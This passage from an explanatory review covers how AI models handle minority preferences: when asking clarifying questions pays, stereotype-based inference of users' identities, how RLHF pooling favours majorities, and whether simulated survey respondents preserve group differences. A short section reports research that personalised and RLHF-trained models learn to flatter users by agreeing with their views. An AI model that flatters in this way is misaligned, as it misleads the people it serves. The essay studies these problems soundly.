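Never asking gives an average of α*n*, because the majority gets everything it wants and the minority gets nothing. Asking one question gives everyone *n* − 1. The question therefore pays on average only if

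*n*(1 − α) > 1.

That takes more than ten preferences when the minority is one in ten, and more than a hundred when only one person in a hundred holds the value.

The threshold drops when a wrong guess is worse than a question. If a wrong guess is *L* times as bad as answering a question, the rule becomes *Ln*(1 − α) > 1. In the earlier example of gelatine in a medicine capsule, there is one preference and about one user in a hundred objects, so asking is better if a mistake is more than 100 times as bad as a question. It could easily be that bad for someone whose religion forbids gelatine, but opening an email with "Hi" instead of "Dear" would not be.

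Noise makes answers less informative. If the noise rate *p* is 0.1 and a visitor picks a café over a museum, she may be one of the 10 per cent who generally want cafés, or she may be a museum lover making an exception. The two are equally likely, because 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1. A single answer makes the minority type the better guess only if *p* is smaller than the minority's share. For a type that makes up 1 per cent of users, a noise rate of 2 per cent is already too high, and the assistant would need more than one answer to recognise such a user.

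### Giving more weight to people who lose out

A plain average counts a lost point the same whether the person has five others or none. Park and colleagues also consider a measure that gives more weight to people who do badly:

*W* = E[*U*^(1 − γ)] / (1 − γ).

Here E means the average over users, and a higher γ gives more weight to those with low utility. At γ = 0 the formula gives the plain average, and at γ = 0.5 it gives twice the average square root of utility. In the itinerary example with γ = 0.5, never asking scores 2 × 0.9 × √6 ≈ 4.41 and asking scores 2 × √5 ≈ 4.47. Asking is the better policy for any γ above about 0.42.

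With noisy preferences, the best number of questions at first rises with γ, at least when the noise is low, but then falls back to zero. At very high values of γ, the best number depends almost entirely on how many users end up with zero utility, which happens when every guess is wrong. That is least likely when the assistant makes as many guesses as possible and hedges them, for instance by mixing museums and cafés. This odd result depends on the assumption that a question loses as much utility as a wrong guess, so asking about everything leaves every user with zero utility.

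Park and colleagues tested the idea on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as liked and the other eight as not liked, and treated asking a question as 0.3 times as bad as guessing wrong. The assistant asked about some kinds and filled in the most likely answers for the rest. Asking four questions gave the best average result. The best number of questions rose to nine with γ at 5, and to all ten with γ at 10.

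The test shows that the best number of questions depends on how much inequality matters, but it doesn't show that asking ten questions would serve people best. Asking about all ten kinds of sushi gives everyone a score of 10 − 3 = 7. An assistant that asked nothing and guessed that everyone disliked all ten kinds would be wrong exactly twice for each person, so everyone would score 8. Park and colleagues didn't consider that policy, because their assistant always filled in the most likely answers. The policy scores well only because correctly guessing a dislike counts as much as correctly guessing a favourite.

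The theory also assumes that there are two types of user with opposite tastes, that answering is equally tiresome for everyone, and that the assistant has accurate figures for how common each type is. The last assumption matters most for people who keep their values private. In the earlier survey of 1,000 people, 20 per cent held a particular value, but only 8.6 per cent of those who answered held it. An assistant relying on the lower figure would not start asking until 12 preferences were at stake, although asking would be worthwhile from six.

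### Guessing who the user is

Unlike the user's request in Park and colleagues' model, which contains no clue to her type, real conversations contain many clues that language models use to infer who the user is. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) studied this in *Reading Between the Prompts*, using 14,000 constructed conversations and three small open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. In some conversations, the simulated user stated an age, gender, race or social class; in others, the user gave no such information. The user then made six rounds of requests for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits that were either neutral or, like miso soup or beer, stereotypically linked to one group.

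To see what the models had inferred, Neplenbroek and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the user's group from a model's internal activity. When users hadn't stated their race but mentioned stereotypically Asian interests, the probe classed them as Asian in 98.8 per cent of Gemma's conversations, compared with 7.4 per cent when the topics were neutral. For Llama, the figures were 24.6 per cent and zero.

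Users would have had trouble noticing that the models were making assumptions about them based on stereotypes. When a user asked outright, "What is my race?", the models almost never named the stereotyped group. But when asked for a story about a festival "from my culture" after a conversation about stereotypically Asian interests, Llama wrote one with Korean street food and K-pop.

Stating an identity helped but did not always override stereotypes. In Gemma's conversations, when white users mentioned interests stereotypical of another race, the probe assigned them to that race more often than to their stated one. The same happened to non-binary users whose interests were stereotypically male or female. Llama retained stated identities best, but still registered the wrong gender in up to 38.6 per cent of conversations.

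Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to correct the models by adjusting their internal activity in the direction the probe associated with a particular group. This worked when the user had stated an identity. By the end of the conversation, the models rated the stated group most likely in more than 77 per cent of cases. When the user had not stated an identity, the researchers pushed the models towards "no information" instead. That generally failed, and the models' answers mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

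These conversations were unusually full of stereotypes, and newer, larger models may behave differently. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used 14.8 million prompts to test OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and two small open models. The prompts asked for advice on health, pay and the law in cases where the user's race and gender should make no difference. The researchers signalled race through a first name, African American dialect, a real person's earlier conversation with an AI system, or a direct statement.

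Cues for the same group often had different effects. Tonneau and colleagues measured how each cue changed answers to the same prompts, compared with no cue. The changes had an average correlation of only about 0.66 when different kinds of cue signalled the same race, but about 0.98 when the same kind of cue signalled different races. The form of the cue therefore mattered more than the group it signalled. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one cue suggested that Black users got more favourable answers while another suggested the opposite. A researcher who tested only one cue would have found a different direction of bias from the majority of cues 32.4 per cent of the time for race and 22.6 per cent for gender.

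Tonneau and colleagues also asked the models to infer each user's race, with "unknown" as an option. All three models inferred that the user was Black less than 2 per cent of the time when given Black people's earlier conversations. Neplenbroek and colleagues found far higher rates for some groups, probably because they used six rounds of deliberately chosen stereotypes, and real conversations contain fewer. When there was no cue, the two small models nearly always guessed "white", much as imputation software defaults to the most common variant, while GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown".

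Answers could also change without the model inferring a user's race. OLMo never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect produced larger racial differences in its answers than in any other model's. So stopping a model from inferring race might not stop it from treating people differently because of how they write.

Guessing someone's race also differs from guessing her values, which Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) come closer to testing in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*. They gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, a user's opinions on abortion, gun rights, vaccination and diversity programmes, either in the user's settings or through its memory of earlier chats. The opinions were typical of Republican or Democratic voters, but they never named a party. They then asked eight questions on other topics. Answers for the Republican-leaning user mentioned "economy" and "local" more,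 while answers for the Democratic-leaning user mentioned "democracy" and "global" more.

ChatGPT had evidently used four opinions to predict others. Such predictions would be right for many users, because political opinions tend to go together. They would be least reliable for someone with an unusual mixture of views, such as a person who opposes abortion and supports gun control, but the study included no such user. The researchers used only three accounts and compared the answers mainly by reading them. The answers given to the user who had expressed no opinions were closer to the Democratic-leaning user's than to the other user's.

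### Whether assistants ask

Asking would avoid many of these guesses, but language models often don't ask even when they could recognise that a request is unclear. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave models ambiguous questions. The models often said a question was ambiguous when asked whether it was, but when simply given the question, they overwhelmingly answered without asking what the user meant. Supplying relevant documents made the models even less likely to ask.

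An unstated preference can be harder to notice than an ambiguous question. "Plan me a day in Lisbon" has only one meaning, and nothing in the wording shows that the user avoids churches. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) notes that most work on clarification has dealt with requests that have several valid meanings, and introduces a test based on real requests with unspoken aims. Assistants also shouldn't ask about everything, so *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) scores them on whether they find the user's goal without unnecessary questions. This is close to the trade-off in Park and colleagues' model.

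Pranav M R and colleagues tested whether training could teach a model to ask better questions. They define the value of a question as the best result the assistant can expect after hearing the answer, minus the best it can expect now. In the six-stop itinerary, that is 6 − 5.4 = 0.6, which is less than the penalty of 1 for asking.

Researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to ask users for details missing from an image request. Each exercise began with a very detailed description of a photograph. Another language model removed between one and 15 details and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. Qwen then questioned a simulated user, a language model that had the full description but revealed only what Qwen asked about. Qwen earned a higher reward when its final description contained more of the missing details.

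When allowed one question for each missing detail, the untrained model recovered 27.7 per cent of the details and the trained model recovered 78.2 per cent. When they couldn't ask any questions, they recovered 14.8 and 13.6 per cent respectively, so training had improved the model's questions but not its guesses. The trained model was less good at deciding when to stop asking. When it could choose how many questions to ask, it asked fewer and recovered fewer details.

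The improvement carried over to real people. Seventy-six participants each saw a picture, wrote a request for a matching image and answered as many questions as they liked. The trained model's images were closer to the originals, and participants answered an average of 2.81 questions per image with it and 4.90 with the untrained model. They also spent less time on each image with the trained model, although both the questions and the answers were longer.

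This task was easier than finding out what someone values. The participants could look at the picture whenever they were unsure, but people have no such picture of their values and may form some preferences only during the conversation. The reward also counted the average share of details recovered, so a model trained this way earns little reward by asking about something that matters to one user in a hundred, which is also why the assistant with the best average never asks the café lover.

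Tests that use simulated users may not reveal this weakness. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) examines how GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and four other models clarify what users want from software, with GPT-5.6-Sol playing the users. In 95.8 per cent of cases, human judges could tell which kind of user it was playing. But a simulated user can reveal a rare value only if the test's designers included it or the model playing the user supplies it.

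A clarifying question can also make users less alert to the assistant's other guesses. *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that people who had answered clarifying questions could feel better understood and be more willing to accept an answer that still had problems. Someone who has told an assistant she is vegetarian may assume it has also allowed for her religious fast. An assistant could reduce this risk by listing the assumptions it is still making.

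### What developers tell models to assume

Developers' published rules call for a good deal of guessing by models. In its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI told them to offer a robust answer or a safe guess when a user's intent was unclear, stating their assumptions and asking questions where appropriate. The company revised the document in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation, but should still treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of what people value.

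Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revised rules also include a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. Such context could help a user with rare values, but Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's results show that a model can also use a few remembered opinions to guess the rest of someone's politics.

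Writing rules for a model doesn't guarantee that it will follow them. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. One such case is deciding whether to bother most users with a question that matters to only a few.

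Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models tells Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally and to pay attention to underlying goals and unstated standards. Anthropic also warns Claude against making the world less diverse. For requests that someone might misuse, it suggests imagining everyone who could plausibly have sent the same message and choosing the response policy that would be best overall. Applying that exercise to the itinerary would at least bring the café lover to mind, but she would still get six museums if "best overall" means best on average.

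## What training on pooled preferences does to minority preferences

An assistant's guesses about what people want come partly from its training, in which developers pool many raters' choices into a single score for each answer. Pooling can hide how strongly a minority feels, and training on the pooled score can lead the assistant to give the answer a modest majority prefers almost every time.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

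The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) divides it into three steps. First, developers take a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on examples of good answers. They then have it write pairs of answers to prompts, ask raters to pick the better answer in each pair, and train a reward model to score answers in line with those choices. Finally, they adjust the assistant so its answers earn higher scores.

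The scores usually rest on the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A beats B) = exp(*r*(A)) / [exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))].

Here *r* is an answer's score and exp is the exponential function. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, and a larger gap makes the choice more predictable. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. If 60 per cent of raters choose A, the best fit puts A's score above B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

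The formula treats disagreement as noise, as though all raters shared one preference and sometimes chose the other answer by chance. A hundred people who each waver between A and B can produce the same 60/40 split as 60 people who always want A and 40 who always want B.

### What the comparisons leave out

Suppose 60 raters mildly prefer A and 40 strongly prefer B. If they could rate each answer out of 10, they would give these ratings:

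| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the 60 | 6 | 5 |
| Each of the 40 | 1 | 9 |
| Average | 4.0 | 6.6 |

B is much better on average, but A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons and gets the higher score. Suppose instead that the 40 preferred B only mildly, rating it 6 and A 5. A would then be slightly better on average, at 5.6 to 5.4, but the raters would make exactly the same choices, so nobody could tell from the choices which situation was real.

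Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which answer has the higher average value. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' choices but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom are well off. Most customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US award for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This saves richer students a little time, but poorer ones may lose their chance to afford college.

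Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the pooled scores rank the answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, which here means an answer's average share of wins against the alternatives. With more than two answers, this ranking can differ from the majority's preference. Suppose 60 raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 rank them B, C, A.

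| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A. Without C in the comparisons, A would come first. A minority's favourite can therefore do well if the majority ranks it second, but that depends on which other answers are available. The rule also rewards dishonesty. If the 60 pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40 per cent and A would win.

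Pooling does less harm when the hidden differences between raters are random noise that affects every answer alike. The scores then rank answers by their average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that giving less weight to strong preferences can be an advantage, because an assistant that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

### From 60/40 to nearly always A

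A reward model that recorded the 60/40 split perfectly could still produce an assistant that almost never gave answer B. In the last step of RLHF, developers look for the set of answer probabilities π that maximises

average score − β × KL(π, π₀).

The KL term measures how far π has moved from the starting model's probabilities, π₀, and β sets the penalty for moving. The best solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(*r*/β). If a share *p* of raters prefer A to B, it follows that

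new odds of A = old odds of A × [*p*/(1 − *p*)]^(1/β).

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to the 10th or even the 100th power. For a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer, the formula implies these chances of giving A:

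| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The result also depends on the starting model. With β at 1 and raters split 60/40 in favour of A, a model that gave A 90 per cent of the time before training would give it 93 per cent of the time afterwards, while one that started at 10 per cent would reach only 14 per cent. Xiao and colleagues stress that this bias remains even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. They use the term "preference collapse" for the case where the starting model almost never gives an answer and the trained model may not give it at all, however many raters like it. In their tests on two small models, the starting model often put nearly all the probability on one answer of a pair, while the reward model was much more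 evenly divided.

Stopping training early reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because the training objective is still lopsided. Xiao and colleagues instead replace the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers, chosen so that the best solution gives A 60 per cent of the time. The bonus would also encourage gibberish if it applied to every possible string of text, so they limit it to answers that are reasonably likely under the starting model. On Llama-2-7B, this reduced the mismatch between the assistant's preferences and the reward model's by 29 per cent. It also more than doubled the average length of the answers and made the text somewhat less predictable, which usually means less fluent. Because the method still matches the assistant to the reward model, it doesn't restore whatever information the pooled scores had already lost.

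Slocum and colleagues offer a similar correction with an adjustable strength. At full strength it would reproduce the raters' split, but the answers began to get worse, and a middle setting worked best. They suggest that favouring the majority sometimes helps because it cancels out careless ratings. In their data, raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time, and much of that disagreement may have been noise. A developer who sees a 60/40 split can't tell whether the 40 per cent hold a minority view or made mistakes, and the right correction depends on which.

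### When a user asks for the other answer

When the assistant knows nothing about a user, always giving A is right more often than a random draw, as it was with the survey fills. A one-sided default may do little harm if users can override it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether users can still do so after training.

Researchers trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards one end or the other of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism and collectivism. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers, one for each end of a dimension. With the simplest training method, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, topics the training had left out.

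As training continued, the models also became worse at giving the other side's answer when told to. At first they could answer for either side, but by the end Llama-3.1 could rarely do both on the same question and usually couldn't identify which answer matched the side it had been asked to take. The ability to argue for the other side in free text lasted longer but eventually declined too.

Briefly training Llama-3.1 to identify the matching answers brought its success on new questions back above 90 per cent and left its default mostly unchanged. Developers may therefore be able to keep a one-sided default without losing the model's ability to depart from it. However, the two tasks had similarly worded instructions, which may explain part of the recovery.

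Most of these runs used data that favoured one side every time, a much stronger push than a 60/40 split, and commercial training mixes many goals. The result still matters for assistants that ask questions, because explaining a minority preference doesn't help a user if the model can no longer act on it.

### What 15,000 people and 21 models prefer

Raters can choose only among the answers they are shown, and language models tend to write answers with similar values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, for Meta's Community Alignment project. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday chatbot requests, such as for travel suggestions or help with writing. The researchers had selected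 three of the four answers to express contrasting or balanced values.

The main analysis used two dimensions that account for much of the variation in values around the world. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy. In every country, participants' average position was near the middle, but substantial numbers leaned towards each of the four combinations of these values.

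All 21 models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expressive values. Their English answers were almost entirely of this kind, and only 41 per cent of people's scores fell within the range those answers covered. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models became more traditional in Hindi. GPT-4o, which classified the answers, had agreed with the researchers' own labels 80 to 91 per cent of the time. The models predate today's, so the exact figures may no longer hold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) cautions that similar wording need not mean similar ideas, but this test compared the values that the answers expressed.

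Developers usually produce the answers that raters compare by sampling one model several times, so each answer is a separate draw from the same skewed distribution. If a model gave a traditional answer one time in 25, four samples would include at least one only about 15 per cent of the time (1 − 0.96⁴). When none appears, a rater who wants a traditional answer must choose among answers she doesn't want, and the data record her as preferring one of them. Hot-deck imputation has the same limitation, because it can fill a gap only with an answer that a donor gave.

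Making the sampling more random didn't reliably help, because it changed the wording of the answers more than the values they expressed. Zhang and colleagues got better results by asking one model to write four answers with diverse values at once. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

| Sets of four with at least one answer expressing | Separate samples | Written together |
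|---|---|---|
| Traditional values | 15% | 60% |
| Survival values | 30% | 53% |

They then tested whether models could learn each kind of value from such data, using an AI judge in place of raters who held it. When the answers came from separate samples, fine-tuned models beat the originals at expressing the value only about half the time, roughly chance, even when the samples came from 21 different models. When the answers were written together, the rate rose to around 70 to 90 per cent. The models evidently could express these values but seldom did so unprompted. A set of four answers still has little room for a value that one person in a hundred holds, and it can include that value only if the model generates it.

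The resulting dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from only five countries. *PLURAL* (2026) covers 20 countries with synthetic preferences based on a large international values survey. It draws on 100 participants per country, so a value held by 1 per cent of a country's people has about a 37 per cent chance of being absent from that country's sample (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

### Whose opinions reward models favour

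*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared how seven open reward models scored the possible answers to US opinion-survey questions with how 60 demographic groups answered them. How closely a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model, but the groups ranked similarly across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education, and further from some religious groups and people with more extreme political views. Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a particular group didn't overcome these leanings.

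That pattern is surprising because earlier research, cited in Gârbacea's *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), found that language models' own opinions were closer to those of liberal, educated, Western people. One possible explanation is that a reward model scoring all survey options about equally will most resemble groups whose members are evenly divided, whatever the options are. Elle's results show that reward models treat groups unequally, but they are weak evidence about which groups a finished assistant will favour.

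A reward model gets some of its values from the language model it is built on, rather than from raters. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) documented this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. When a prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama preferred "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. The difference was already present in the underlying language models and was hard to train away. Where raters' comparisons contain little information about a value, the reward model probably relies on what it learned from general text.

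### Training for groups and dissenters

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), by Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues, proposes learning separate reward models for different groups of raters and training the assistant to do as well as possible for whichever group fares worst, instead of maximising the average. In the earlier example, always giving A leaves the 40 with a rating of 1, and always giving B leaves the 60 with a rating of 5. Choosing B about 56 per cent of the time gives both groups an average rating of about 5.4.

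The rule ignores how large the groups are. If one rater in a hundred strongly preferred B, the rule would still give B 56 per cent of the time, and 99 people would each lose about half a point so that one person could gain more than four. It also needs ratings that are comparable between groups, which pairwise choices don't provide. Someone, or some algorithm, must also define the groups, and a minority spread thinly across all of them would remain hidden in each group's average.

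Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range signals to developers that raters may disagree for reasons missing from the data. To test this, they mixed comparisons from raters who judged helpfulness with comparisons from raters who judged harmlessness. The answers explained a share of at least 0.77 of the variation in scores for either set alone, but only 0.53 for the mixture, so the method detected the conflict without information about which criterion each rater had used.

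A developer can then train the assistant to avoid answers with a low score at the bottom of their range. In the same test, standard scoring rated a harmful answer above a safe one for 25 per cent of prompts designed to trick a model. Scoring answers by the bottom of their range reduced this to 13 per cent, but accuracy in judging helpfulness fell by about two points. This approach could protect a minority that strongly dislikes an answer, but it could also make the assistant avoid anything that anyone dislikes. It also doesn't reveal who disagrees or what they would prefer.

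Even methods that predict each rater's judgments separately work best for people who agree with others. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 such methods on 46 sets of ratings covering matters such as hate speech, politeness and social norms. The more a rater disagreed with the others, the larger the prediction errors for that rater. Errors were not significantly smaller for raters who had supplied more ratings. Some dissenters may have been careless, which would make their judgments hard for any method to predict. But one would also expect this pattern from methods that fill gaps in one person's ratings by borrowing from everyone else's.

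Dierking and colleagues suggest letting developers set a target for how often each side of an issue should appear across the assistant's answers, and penalising departures from it during training. In two preliminary tests, the mix of views moved closer to the target, and the assistant still learned what the reward model favoured on another issue. The developer still has to choose the target.

### A reward model for each person

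Gârbacea argues that developers should learn individual preferences instead of pooled ones. If 60 per cent of raters want direct answers and 40 per cent want careful caveats, the same assistant can give each person the kind she prefers. A developer can store a compact profile of each user, train a small add-on to the model for her, or put her past conversations in the prompt. Gârbacea cites gains of 15 to 30 per cent over unpersonalised models on a standard benchmark.

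These methods help most once the assistant knows the user. With a new user, it must start from what it has learned about other people, and Lowmanstone and colleagues' results suggest that this will work worst for users who disagree with the majority.

Personalisation can also cause problems when it captures someone's preferences accurately. People often like being agreed with, so a reward model trained on one person's approval may learn to reward flattery. Pooled training carries this risk too. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites evidence that some kinds of flattery increase after RLHF, perhaps because raters favour answers that support their own views. But a personal reward model can predict much more accurately which views its user wants supported. Gârbacea accepts that personalisation could trap people in filter bubbles, fix their present values in place and make them easier to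 manipulate, and recommends keeping the same safety limits for everyone. Such limits could stop an assistant from helping someone do harm, but not necessarily from agreeing with everything she says.

The isolation would also affect other people. If every user hears only views like her own, members of a minority may be well served while nobody else learns that their view exists. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, therefore treat personalisation as a different goal from representing a population. On contested questions, an assistant can instead set out the range of views that people actually hold, so that the 60 and the 40 both find their own view and encounter the other. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found only four that pursued this goal and met their standards for evidence. All four drew the range of views from a whole population, and none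 checked whether it included the views held within particular subgroups.

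## How well simulated respondents preserve differences between groups

An assistant can describe the range of views in a community only if its model represents those views accurately. Researchers can test this with simulated respondents, which are language models asked to answer a survey as a particular person or kind of person would. When real people have answered the same questions, researchers can compare the two sets of answers to see which guesses are wrong and which differences between groups are missing from the simulated answers. Market-research firms such as Toluna and Qualtrics already sell panels of simulated respondents built from real people's data.

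### What a profile tells the model

Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, tested how well language models reproduce group differences in two surveys of Americans. They used 1,000 people's answers to 63 questions about economic inequality from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey, and 1,513 people's answers to 27 questions about national identity and citizenship from the 2023 International Social Survey Programme (ISSP). For each question, they hid a person's answer and gave the model eight of her other answers. Then they added her profile of 15 recorded facts, such as age, income, race and religion, and measured what changed.

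They ran eleven open-weight models on both surveys, and three hosted models from OpenAI and Anthropic on the Pew survey only. For comparison, they fitted a simple statistical model (a regression) to the same information. The regression had a large advantage because it learned from other people's answers to the question it was predicting, so nobody can build one for a question that no survey has asked. But its results show how much the profile and the eight answers could reveal.

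A difference between two groups counted as real if their answers were at least 5 percentage points apart and the gap was unlikely to be due to chance. A model reproduced the difference if its answers showed a gap in the same direction that met the same criteria. The Pew survey had 1,281 real differences. Given only the eight earlier answers, the median open model reproduced 23 per cent of these differences and the regression reproduced 42 per cent. Adding the person's profile raised the model's figure to 42 per cent and the regression's to 82 per cent.

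The median model also shrank differences between groups to about a fifth of their real size in both surveys. Filling in 80 per cent of the answers from a common pool that ignored group membership would shrink them by roughly the same amount. In the Pew survey, for instance, the share who thought the federal government should not make reducing economic inequality a priority was 20 points lower among Black respondents than among White ones. Seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other, even though the prompt stated each person's race. The regression put them 17 points apart.

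Adding the profile did little to improve other estimates. Between 22 and 51 per cent of a model's answers would have had to change to match how the whole sample had answered, compared with about 2 per cent of the regression's. The profile reduced the median model's figure by less than one percentage point.

### Answering from the label

To find out where the models' group differences came from, Wang and colleagues shuffled the profiles so that each person's eight answers appeared beside another person's age, income, race and religion. They then sorted the models' new answers by people's real groups and again by the groups shown in the profiles. Group differences should appear in the first sorting if a model relies on the person's own answers, and in the second if it relies on the profile.

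People with household incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely than people with incomes of $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. In the median model's simulated answers, the gap between people whose prompts showed those two income levels was 51 points. When the researchers grouped the same answers by people's real incomes, the gap was 2 points.

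Across the whole Pew survey, the median model reproduced 36 per cent of the real differences when responses were sorted by the profile shown, but only 12 per cent when they were sorted by people's real groups. The figures for the ISSP were 25 and 12 per cent.

Giving weight to the label is reasonable in itself. We would expect someone who earns over $100,000 to be more likely to own shares, and the regression's predictions also followed the shuffled profiles. But the regression made more use of each person's answers than the language models did. When its predictions were sorted by people's real groups, they reproduced 27 per cent of the group differences in the Pew survey and 15 per cent of those in the ISSP. The language models therefore left a good deal of useful information unused in the Pew survey, but not much in the ISSP.

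Wang and colleagues also gave seven of the models only the profile of 15 facts, without the eight earlier answers. The models reproduced 40 per cent of the Pew differences, compared with 42 per cent when they had the answers too. Each of the 1,000 people had a unique combination of facts and answers, but the models still answered mostly as a typical member of that person's group would.

Companies often test whether simulated panels reproduce known group differences. A panel could pass this test by giving rich people more shares and poor people fewer, without capturing anything about the individuals.

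### Circumstances survive better than attitudes

The models did much better on people's circumstances, such as their debts and savings, than on their attitudes, such as what they thought the government should provide. These are the shares of real Pew differences that each kind of model reproduced:

| | Real differences | Median language model | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | 474 | 76% | 92% |
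| Attitudes | 807 | 22% | 77% |

Among differences of 20 points or more, the median model reproduced 92 per cent of those in circumstances but only 34 per cent of those in attitudes, so the models didn't do worse on attitudes simply because those differences were smaller and harder to detect. Wang and colleagues had already looked at some of the results when they divided the questions this way, so the finding needs a fresh test. It is plausible, though, because income, age and education largely determine whether someone has savings, while attitudes vary widely within every group.

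In the median model, the typical religious difference in attitudes was zero, while differences in circumstances between the same religious groups kept 63 per cent of their actual size. In the ISSP, which asked mainly about attitudes, differences by ethnic origin shrank to 1 per cent of their actual size. The regression recovered roughly half the size of these religious and ethnic differences, so enough information was available to preserve them in part.

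The models reversed some differences between groups. Catholics in the Pew survey were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for ensuring an adequate income in retirement, but seven of the eleven models predicted that atheists would say this more often. In the ISSP, people of Mexican origin were more likely than people of English origin to think American ancestry important for being truly American, and six models predicted the opposite. The regression didn't reverse any ethnic difference of this kind, so the models may have picked up these associations from text about the groups.

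Across both surveys, about one in nine of the differences that the models detected were in the wrong direction. For ethnic origin in the ISSP, almost half were. Average scores can hide such reversals. With the profile, Llama 3.1 8B's average error on the Pew group differences fell by 1.9 points, but the number of differences it reversed rose by 104.

If an assistant guessed in the same way, learning that a user was Catholic might help it estimate her savings but not her views on pensions. Its guesses could be worse for smaller religious groups, but Wang and colleagues compared only groups with at least 30 respondents, so their results can't confirm this.

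### Why other studies find exaggerated differences

Pew's own experiment seems to contradict these findings. Pew gave a language model the profiles and earlier answers of people on its survey panel and had it complete new questionnaires for them. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal. The companion report, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), concludes that the simulated respondents estimated the public mood poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

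Both results can be right, because a model can flatten differences between groups or within them. Wang, Shan and Ku measured whether groups looked too similar to each other. An earlier paper by Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson, *Large Language Models That Replace Human Participants …* (2025), used "flatten" for portraying a group as more uniform than its members really are. Suppose that 70 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another support some policy. The two kinds of flattening have opposite effects on the gap:

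| | Group A in favour | Group B in favour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Groups too alike | 58% | 52% | 6 points |
| Each group too uniform | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| Both at once | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

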